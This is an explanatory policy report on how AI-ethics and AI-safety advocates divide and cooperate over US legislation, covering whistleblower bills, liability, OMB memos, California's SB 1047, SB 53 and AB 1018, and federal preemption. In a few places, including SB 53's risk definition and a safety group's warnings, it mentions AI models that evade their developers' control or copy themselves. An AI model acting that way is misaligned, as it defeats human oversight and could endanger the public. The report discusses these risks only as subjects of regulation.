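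Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system, while the Great American AI Act draft would require the largest developers to report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the draft's rules. Even under a compulsory system, companies can report only the incidents they have noticed.

Unlike a break-in, discrimination often has no specific date and no victim who can discover it. A woman whom hiring software ranks too low sees only a rejection, and the pattern appears when someone compares thousands of applications. A form for reporting sudden failures would miss this pattern, even if it had a box for discrimination. The ethics camp would also need a channel for complaints and regular statistics on how software treats different groups.

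Documentation is the clearest case of a tool passing from the ethics camp to the safety camp. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents stating what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. Large developers now publish longer "system cards", which also report tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons. One document can serve both camps if the company has tested for both kinds of harm.

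Both camps also have similar complaints about what companies don't disclose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found concerns about transparency and reproducibility in both camps' research literature. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues cited an assessment in which companies met an average of only 25% of the criteria for disclosing how they enforced their policies and evaluated their models.

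But a law can add disclosures that one camp wants while removing ones that the other wants. Under the FRONTIER Act, frontier developers would have to publish information about their models and write plans for managing severe risks. Saxena reports that the original draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The Center for AI Safety had backed scrutiny of training data in 2023.

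### Protecting people who speak up

Workers in both camps have found it hard to criticise their employers. Ifeoma Ozoma, who accused Pinterest of discrimination, campaigned for a 2021 California law that lets workers talk about workplace discrimination and harassment despite confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the signatories could not rely on ordinary whistleblower laws, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and much of what the signatories feared was legal.

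The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would close part of this gap. It protects employees and contractors, past or present, who report any of three things to their managers, a regulator or Congress:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a breach of any federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
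- a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security

Whistleblowers need only a reasonable belief that they are reporting one of these. Someone whose employer retaliates can complain to the Secretary of Labor, and can usually go to federal court if the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days. A worker who wins gets the job back with double back pay, interest and damages. Employers cannot use a contract to remove these rights or require arbitration first.

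The bill covers more workplaces than its title suggests, because it applies to almost any business that pays workers, and to the use of AI as well as its development. A bank employee who believes that the bank's lending software breaks federal discrimination law could report it. But the bill still treats the camps' concerns differently. An engineer can report a dangerous experiment even if it is legal. An employee who finds that hiring software marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods can report it only if they reasonably believe that it breaks a federal law, or can connect it to safety, health or national security.

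Despite this difference, a broad group supported the bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 organisations that signed a letter backing the bill in June 2025. They include the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, which campaign on the safety of frontier models, and the National Employment Law Project, which represents the interests of low-wage workers. The Center for Democracy & Technology and several whistleblower organisations also signed. The letter mentions both powerful models released without proper safeguards and digital harms to young people. It is stronger evidence than the Center for AI Safety's statement because organisations with different priorities signed the same letter backing a specific bill. However, neither AI Now nor the Center for AI Safety signed it.

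Whistleblower protection may attract such support because the camps don't have to compete over it. Protecting an engineer who warns about a bioweapon takes almost nothing from a bank employee who reports discrimination, whereas an inspector who examines one problem has less time for another. The camps do compete if legislators narrow the definition of a protected disclosure. Sayidali and colleagues contrast Grassley's bill with California's SB 53, which protects safety disclosures only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also reduced the number of people the California law protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

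Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections, but organisations from both camps objected to its limits on state law.

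### Making companies pay for harm

Liability appeals to both camps because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The ethics camp can often start from existing law. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, cites a joint statement in which agencies that enforce consumer protection and civil rights law said their existing powers apply to automated systems. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Mackenzie Arnold, who worked at the Legal Priorities Project, argued for covering present and future risks together. Arnold warned that courts might penalize the wrong companies or leave victims without compensation.

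Liability has a different weakness for each kind of harm. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is only $50 million, and it has too little reason to be careful. Now suppose a hiring tool unlawfully costs 10,000 applicants $5,000 each, and only one in 100 finds out and wins a case. Together the applicants lose $50 million, but the vendor pays only $500,000.

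The remedies differ too. Legislators could guard against the catastrophe by requiring insurance or letting officials stop a company before anything goes wrong. For the hiring tool, they could require employers to tell applicants about the software, and they could let applicants sue as a group. A bill with only the safety camp's remedies would do little for the applicants, although both camps could truthfully call it a liability bill.

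In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Its value to the ethics camp would depend on which harms it covers and whether injured people can sue.

### How federal rules combined both concerns

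Transformer cites President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as a measure both camps supported, but the order dealt with their concerns in separate parts, so each camp could support it for the parts it wanted. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. The order also directed agencies to address discrimination by AI in areas such as housing, public benefits and hiring by federal contractors.

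The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) went further towards a common procedure in its guidance on agencies' own use of AI. Its November 2023 draft divided risky uses into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI (OMB, 2023). The final memo, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, kept both categories in March 2024.

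Agencies had to follow the same basic steps for safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI. According to Crowell's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, they had to assess a system's purpose, risks and data before using it, and test it in realistic conditions. They were not to use it if the expected benefits did not outweigh the risks. The National Law Review notes that agencies had extra duties concerning fairness and discrimination for rights-impacting AI.

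The two labels don't match the two camps well, despite the similar names. The memo mostly joined civil rights and ordinary product safety. "Safety-impacting" AI included software for controlling dams, power grids and medical devices. Because the memo applied to AI that agencies used, it barely covered the risk of a company losing control of a model during development.

President Trump's revocation of the executive order did not automatically cancel the memo, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. OMB replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which has a single category of "high-impact" AI. This category covers access to employment and government services, human health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets, as the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains. Agencies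 must still test these systems before using them and write impact assessments, according to ML Strategies, though Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that they can waive requirements with a justification.

The special process for risky uses survived the change of president, according to FedScoop, but the separate duties on equity and algorithmic discrimination did not. A count of policy tools would show continuity between the memos, even though the assessments no longer had to cover one of the ethics camp's main concerns. Merging the categories simplified the rule but also made that omission easier to miss.

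### Triggers, licences and open models

The camps have made less progress on deciding which systems a law should cover. Many safety proposals base this on the amount of computation used in training. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the reporting threshold of 10^26 in Biden's order. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer would have had to report it.

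A trigger based on the computation used to train a model is easy to check, works before release, and exempts most companies. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The trigger also misses the ethics camp's typical case, such as hiring software that can reject thousands of people while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. A trigger based on use would cover that software, but it might come too late for a general-purpose model that is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

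Revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a small company can still build something harmful. Accounts of the FRONTIER Act emphasise different criteria. WLRN says audit duties would depend on a company's revenue and resources, while Saxena says obligations would depend on what a system can do. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties, and an employer whose hiring software discriminates would often be one of them.

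The dispute is more than a choice between regulating developers and regulating users. In its brief, AI Now called for rules on general-purpose models throughout the product cycle, so the ethics camp has its own reasons for regulating developers. A law could also combine a computing threshold with a list of uses, such as hiring and lending.

Licensing, which would require developers to get permission before building or releasing certain systems, has divided people along less predictable lines. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) called for federal licences for both general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode AI, had begun by campaigning against an algorithm for deciding who stays in jail before trial, while the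 Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter. The two groups rejected what they called a "false choice" between present and future harms.

When several speakers proposed licences to a Senate committee in 2023, Sarah Myers West, then managing director of AI Now, feared a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would let companies carry on as usual without real liability, according to The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. Her objection applies even to a licence that covers discrimination, because a company could use official approval as a defence after harming someone. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than AI companies, and let the commerce secretary restrict a company's work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company would not need permission to start, but it might still use a clean audit to avoid liability, much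 as West feared it would use a licence.

Open-weight models cause a different kind of disagreement. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. Some safety researchers want to limit the release of the most capable models' parameters, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Biden's order asked for advice on open-weight models, and in July 2024 the government's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks without restricting such models for the time being.

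The ethics camp has no single position on open models. These models let people study and adapt AI without a large company's permission, which appeals to people worried about concentrated power. But in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness alone does little to reduce that concentration, because large companies still control much of the computing power and other resources that AI needs.

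Limits on open weights could also make independent testing harder. Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous research often needs access to a model's internal workings and to an unchanging version of the model, which companies selling closed models rarely provide. A developer could instead give selected researchers access on its own secure computers. That would reduce the risk of theft, but Longpre and colleagues had already heard complaints that company access programmes favoured well-connected people.

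## State bills that treat catastrophic risk and discrimination separately

California has two series of AI bills, which cover different companies. One applies above a certain amount of computing power and deals with catastrophes that the most powerful models might cause. The other deals with software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan.

The clearest pair is Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018, which legislators considered in 2025. Both relied on testing, documentation and disclosure, and early versions of both required independent audits, but they differed in what they counted as harm.

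According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis for legislators, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
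- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

AB 1018 instead applied to "consequential decisions". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes these as decisions with a material effect on the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of something important to a person. The bill listed 16 fields, including employment, housing, health care, insurance and criminal sentencing. Developers would have had to document how accurate their systems were and whether those systems were likely to disadvantage some groups.

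If lending software wrongly refused loans to 100,000 people, SB 53 would not apply, whatever their total losses, because the software is not a frontier model and the refusals are not a single incident. AB 1018 would not have applied to a model that helped someone make a pathogen, because the model would not be making a decision about anyone's job or loan.

The table lists the main California bills. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are usually outside organisations that promote it.

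| Bill | Harm | Trigger | Who must act | Author and sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (April 2024 version) | Catastrophes from hazardous capabilities | More than 10^26 training operations | Developers and operators of large computing clusters | Wiener; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security, Encode Justice | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | Wiener; Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security | Newsom signed it in 2025 |
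| SB 813 and AB 1405 | None of their own | An audit of compliance with state AI rules | AI auditors | McNerney (SB 813), Bauer-Kahan (AB 1405) | Newsom signed both in September 2026 |
| AB 2930 (July 2024 version) | Unlawful discrimination | A tool that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | Developers and users of the tool | Bauer-Kahan, with no outside sponsor | Died in the Senate in 2024 |
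| AB 1018 (July 2025 version) | Inaccurate or discriminatory decisions | A system designed or used for consequential decisions | Developers and users, including public bodies | Bauer-Kahan; SEIU California, TechEquity Action | Died in the Senate in 2026 |
| SB 7 | Misuse of software in managing workers | Automated employment decisions | Employers | McNerney | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| SB 947 | Firing or discipline without a human check | Relying mainly on software to fire or discipline | Employers | McNerney; California Federation of Labor Unions | Newsom signed it in September 2026 |

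### From SB 1047 to a disclosure law

SB 1047 was the more demanding of the two frontier bills. Its sponsors wanted developers to test models before release, restrict any dangerous abilities they found, and be ready to shut a model down. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes penalties of up to 10% of the cost of developing a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The sponsors estimated that such a model would cost at least $100 million, so a first penalty could reach $10 million.

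Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, complaining in his veto message that it took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. That was an argument for regulating uses, which the ethics camp also wants. But he then convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, so the next bill again covered only those.

SB 53 follows that group's report and relies mainly on transparency. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The law sets no standard the plan must meet. To reduce opposition, legislators removed independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

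### From AB 2930 to a law on firing

AB 2930 would have required developers, and some of the organisations using their tools, to assess the risk of "algorithmic discrimination" every year. A company that found a reasonable risk could not have sold or used the tool until it had reduced that risk. People would also have had a right to know when a tool was involved in a decision about them.

Part of the dispute over this bill was about its wording. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the bill at first covered "unjustified" differences in treatment or impact. Google argued that the word had no clear limits and would hold software to a different standard from human decision-makers. After businesses objected, the legislature changed it to "unlawful". The bill still created a new duty to test, but it no longer covered harms that existing discrimination law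 allows. The bill never got a vote on the Senate floor.

Bauer-Kahan tried again with AB 1018, which passed the Assembly 50 to 16 in June 2025. In the Senate she agreed to drop people's right to opt out of automated decisions, delay audits of developers until 2030, and remove audits of the organisations that use the systems. Later amendments also excluded generative AI (California Legislature, *AB 1018*, 2025). This widened the gap between the two series of bills, because the systems SB 53 covers are mostly generative models, which AB 1018 would now exclude even when an employer uses one to screen applicants.

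Bauer-Kahan paused the bill in September 2025. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) reports that it came back in August 2026 in a much narrower form. It then missed the Senate's deadline and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 would have regulated nearly all automated employment decisions, but Newsom vetoed it. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes Newsom's objection that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed a narrower McNerney bill, SB 947. From July 2027, an employer who relies primarily on software to fire or discipline someone must have a human corroborate the decision using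 the underlying records or other evidence, and must tell the worker in writing that software was involved.

The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) lists what SB 947 omits from SB 7: hiring, promotion, evaluations, independent contractors, and most notices before an employer uses the software. SB 947 does forbid software that infers a worker's protected status, such as race, but its requirement for human review doesn't help an applicant whom hiring software rejects. She may still have protection under existing discrimination law and the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions.

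### Rules for auditors that leave the harm open

California's two auditing laws of 2026 belong to neither series. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed them together on 9 September. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state, keep their reports for ten years, and avoid financial or other interests that could bias them. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors with state credentials.

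They define a covered audit as any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. The definition does not mention deaths or discrimination, so an auditor could use the same registration to check hiring software under one statute and a frontier model under another.

These laws do not require any AI company to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). That made agreement easier. SB 53 had lost its audit requirement, and AB 1018 did not pass. The legislature did require independent audits in a third area, the safety of children who use chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

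Bauer-Kahan and McNerney, who wrote the auditing laws, also worked on both sides of the divide. Bauer-Kahan wrote both broad discrimination bills, and McNerney wrote both workplace bills before or while he worked on AI auditing. Nine days after signing the auditing laws, Newsom ordered faster implementation and raised the idea of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier AI companies. If the state places auditors there first, a neutral auditing system will start with the safety camp's concerns.

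### New York, Colorado and Virginia

Other states have also addressed catastrophic risk and discrimination in separate bills. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models, and its definitions of risks and critical incidents resemble those in SB 53. The version that legislators passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York legislators have introduced separate bills on automated decisions.

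Colorado's SB 24-205, as signed in May 2024, required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Many of its provisions appeared in AB 2930, and *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, notes that AB 1018 is similar to the Colorado law. Virginia's legislature passed a bill against algorithmic discrimination in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it a month later.

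### Who supported which bill

Official analyses list the organisations that registered a position on a bill, so readers can check whether the same ones supported both kinds of bill. The comparison below uses the July 2025 list for AB 1018 and the September 2025 list for SB 53. It counts Encode once, although the SB 53 list includes it under three names.

| Organisations | Supporters | Opponents |
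|---|---|---|
| On both bills' lists | 6 | 7 |
| Only on SB 53's list | 48 | 2 |
| Only on AB 1018's list | 51 | 59 |

The six supporters of both bills are SEIU California (a service workers' union), the California Federation of Labor Unions, TechEquity Action, Economic Security California Action, Common Sense Media and Oakland Privacy. Tech Oversight California and the Tech Oversight Project would be a seventh if counted as one organisation. Even then, fewer than 7% of all the supporters backed both bills.

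The opponents overlapped far more. Seven of SB 53's nine opponents also opposed AB 1018, or eight if the "Business Software Association" on one list is the Business Software Alliance on the other. They include the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Some of them said they would oppose SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. Still, the overlap fits Arnold and Toner's warning that two feuding camps face the same industry lobby.

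The six organisations that supported both bills are unions and groups that campaign on privacy, children's safety or economic fairness. None works mainly on catastrophic AI risk. SB 53's other supporters include the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Existential Risk Observatory, but no organisation of that kind registered support for AB 1018. So the only crossover support came from groups closer to the ethics camp, which backed the safety camp's bill.

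A similar comparison for 2024 shows less overlap. Economic Security was the only organisation among both the 41 supporters of SB 1047 and the dozen or so supporters of AB 2930. The increase from one to six may mean that more groups had begun to support both causes. It may also reflect timing, since SB 1047's list comes from an early hearing in April 2024, while SB 53's comes from the last days of the session, after its sponsors had months to find allies.

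These lists are useful evidence about alliances because they record who took a public position, but they do not show how hard anyone worked for a bill or what they would give up for it. A group may be missing because it disagreed, had no lobbyist in Sacramento, or was never asked by the sponsors. The 48 organisations that supported only SB 53 also cannot be treated as the safety camp, because they include parents' groups, a union of iron workers, several businesses and the University of California. The university opposed AB 1018, and the legislature preferred it as the home for a public computing cluster that SB 53 proposed.

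### What each camp said about the other's bills

By April 2024, no well-known ethics organisation had registered a position on SB 1047. All nine registered opponents were business groups. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group not typical of either camp, later called the bill "a tough call" and said it had met opposition from all sides.

Economic Security co-sponsored SB 1047 mainly out of concern about competition rather than extinction. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller companies need. The bill would have required large developers and computing providers to publish their prices, and it would have banned price discrimination. Another co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, warned of models that might copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. Both groups could support the bill because it included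 provisions that addressed each group's concerns.

The Future of Life Institute made an argument about SB 1047 that Gebru might have made. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster, and the institute feared that funding it with private donations would let large technology companies capture the project. It asked the bill's author to limit such donations.

The ethics camp had been silent, but in 2025 some of its members backed SB 53, including TechEquity Action, which sponsored AB 1018. The unions had further reasons to like SB 53, since it protected some whistleblowers and gave labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body planning the public computing cluster. Ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups got another three.

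In the inspectorate example, a high death threshold drove the ethics groups away. In California, several ethics groups supported SB 53 even though its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries excludes most of the harms they campaign on. The most likely reason is that they had their own bill, AB 1018. The example had a single law that determined which harms the country would deal with, whereas a group in California could support SB 53 and also lobby for AB 1018.

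Safety organisations did not return the support. No organisation that works mainly on catastrophic AI risk is on the list of supporters for either AB 2930 or AB 1018. The absence of Encode and the Center for AI Safety is the most surprising, since each had earlier endorsed, in general terms, policies meant to address both kinds of harm. None of the safety organisations registered opposition either, so their silence could mean indifference, a shortage of staff, or reluctance to make enemies in every industry AB 1018 would have affected.

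The ethics side was also divided. ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which both campaign for digital rights, registered their opposition to AB 2930. The California Nurses Association would support it only if the author removed tools that employers use on existing staff. Microsoft said it was "proud to support" the bill at its introduction, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2024). Anthropic supported SB 53, saying the law would formalise practices it and other frontier companies already followed. Each series of bills had a large AI company's support at some point, so it is hard to treat company support as a sign of either camp's politics.

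### Would agreement have produced a single bill?

Committees, constitutional rules or business lobbying might have split catastrophic risk and discrimination into separate bills even if the ethics and safety camps agreed. If so, the separate bills are poor evidence of a division between the camps.

Committee jurisdiction explains little of the separation in California, because the same legislators considered both subjects and could have combined them. The Assembly's privacy committee and the Senate's judiciary committee each considered all four of the broad bills, SB 1047, SB 53, AB 2930 and AB 1018. Bauer-Kahan chaired the privacy committee while she was writing the discrimination bills, and the committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) record her vote for SB 1047.

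California's constitution limits each statute to one subject, but courts interpret the limit broadly. SB 53 combines safety plans, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. AB 1018 covered hiring, mortgages, elections and child protection. A bill on "harmful AI systems" that covered both catastrophic risk and discrimination would probably have been no harder to defend as a single subject than these two. The EU regulates high-risk uses and the most capable general-purpose models in one law, the AI Act.

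A better reason for separate bills is administrative. SB 53 sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, while AB 1018 gave enforcement powers to the Civil Rights Department and the Labor Commissioner, among others. Each body would need different expertise. Drafters could still have put both sets of duties in one bill, with a chapter for each agency.

Business pressure explains more. Nine organisations opposed SB 53, which imposes duties on a handful of companies, while 66 opposed AB 1018, which would have imposed duties on employers, banks, hospitals and public bodies. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, complained that AB 1018 burdened businesses of every size and even low-risk uses, whereas the chamber and its allies complained that SB 53 left small developers out. In *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the Judicial Council of California opposed the bill on behalf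 of the courts unless its author amended it. According to CalMatters (2025), legislative staff thought AB 1018 might cost public bodies hundreds of millions of dollars, although the state's technology department had found that no state agency used high-risk automated systems.

A supporter of both causes would therefore have had good reason to keep them apart. Suppose a frontier bill has a 60% chance of becoming law and a discrimination bill a 20% chance. Let *p* be the chance for a single bill containing both. Someone who values the two equally does better with the combined bill only if

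2*p* > 0.6 + 0.2, or *p* > 40%.

The combined bill would face everyone who opposes either part, so its chance of passing might well be below 20%. If so, separate bills are the sensible choice even for people who agree on priorities.

With the same numbers, the two camps could disagree about tactics. Someone who cares only about discrimination gains from combining the bills whenever *p* is above 20%, while someone who cares only about catastrophes loses unless *p* is above 60%. At 30%, an ethics group would want to add its provisions to the frontier bill, and a safety group would want to keep them out.

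Lobbying pressure can therefore explain the separate bills without any disagreement between the camps, but it explains the lists of supporters less well. Registering support for AB 1018 would not have changed the text of SB 53 or given SB 53's opponents a new clause to attack, and Economic Security supported all four of the broad bills. The safety organisations' absence from the supporters of both discrimination bills suggests that their priorities, or at least the work they had the resources to do, remained separate after two years of drafting in the same committees.

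## The federal fight over overriding state AI laws

In California, separate bills addressed catastrophic risk and discrimination, and each had mostly different supporters. Congress could override both kinds of state law at once by passing a federal law on the same matters, which is called preemption. Technology trade groups want one set of national rules instead of 50 sets of state rules. The AI ethics and AI safety camps have both had more success in state legislatures than in Congress, so they share a reason to oppose preemption.

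AI ethics and AI safety groups can both oppose a federal override without wanting the same state laws. But the federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 threatened different state laws, so comparing them shows which groups kept fighting when the laws most at risk were the other camp's priorities.

### The attempts of 2025

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget package. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This included laws on hiring software as well as frontier models, so both the ethics and safety camps stood to lose. Its backers cut the moratorium to five years, seeking a compromise, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

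Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November. They tried to put it in the annual defence bill, but the text Congress released on 7 December left it out. *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, an open letter of June 2026, attributes the omission to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public.

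Four days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may lead a state to change its law.

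The administration put pressure on Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, one of the ethics camp's most important state laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected to the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides acts like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

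### What the June 2026 draft would have overridden

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have overridden a different set of state laws. For three years, states could not have made or enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft also preserved general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, and people's right to sue under the common law.

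In return, the draft offered federal rules for frontier developers. The strictest applied to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

- They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.
- A licensed outside auditor would check their compliance every six months, and judge whether their precautions were adequate.
- They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

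The draft used the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes routes to such harm similar to those in SB 53, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful autonomous action. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft did not require all the harm to come from a single incident. Sixty deaths in separate accidents might therefore have counted if a frontier model acting without human oversight had contributed to them all.

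The override mainly affected the safety camp's laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning it would make their main requirements national. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Trahan's office also said the draft would simply preempt California's law on training-data summaries and part of its law requiring watermarks on AI-generated content.

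According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would also have required employers announcing a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor to estimate what share of the job losses was due to AI. It would have protected AI workers who reported breaches of federal AI law. But it would also have given auditors immunity from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, so a victim could still have sued the developer but not the auditor who had approved its precautions.

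The table shows how the proposals changed over 18 months.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules it offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years (later five) | None comparable |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and six-monthly audits for the largest frontier developers; layoff notices |
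| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New state duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Similar duties, with annual audits, plus a federal power to halt a dangerous model |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only state laws less protective than the federal one | Expanded incident reporting, plus audits of AI systems that help build new models |

### Why groups whose own laws looked safe opposed the draft

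In an interview with Justin Hendrix, Trahan defended the draft and said she would accept preemption only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). She insisted that states keep full authority where AI affects people directly, such as in housing, hiring, health care and credit. These are the ethics camp's main subjects, so the ethics camp could have stayed out of this fight if each camp defended only its own laws.

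Consumer, labour and civil-society groups organised the largest joint letter against the draft. They mainly argue that regulating how a model is used could not be kept separate from regulating how it is developed. For example, a state can forbid lending software to discriminate by race, but the vendor may have to retrain its model to comply and could then claim that the state was regulating development. The groups make the same argument about a rule against helping users build a bioweapon.

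The letter also argues that "preemption does not have to win in court to win", because a state attorney general with a small budget may decide not to sue. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would receive $5 million if it won a case, with an 80% chance of winning and legal costs of $1 million. The expected gain is 0.8 × $5 million − $1 million, or $3 million. If the company can also argue that federal law overrides the state's, the chance of winning might fall to 50% and the legal costs rise to $3 million, for an expected loss of $500,000. An attorney general who considered only the money would not sue, even though the state would still have a 50% chance of winning.

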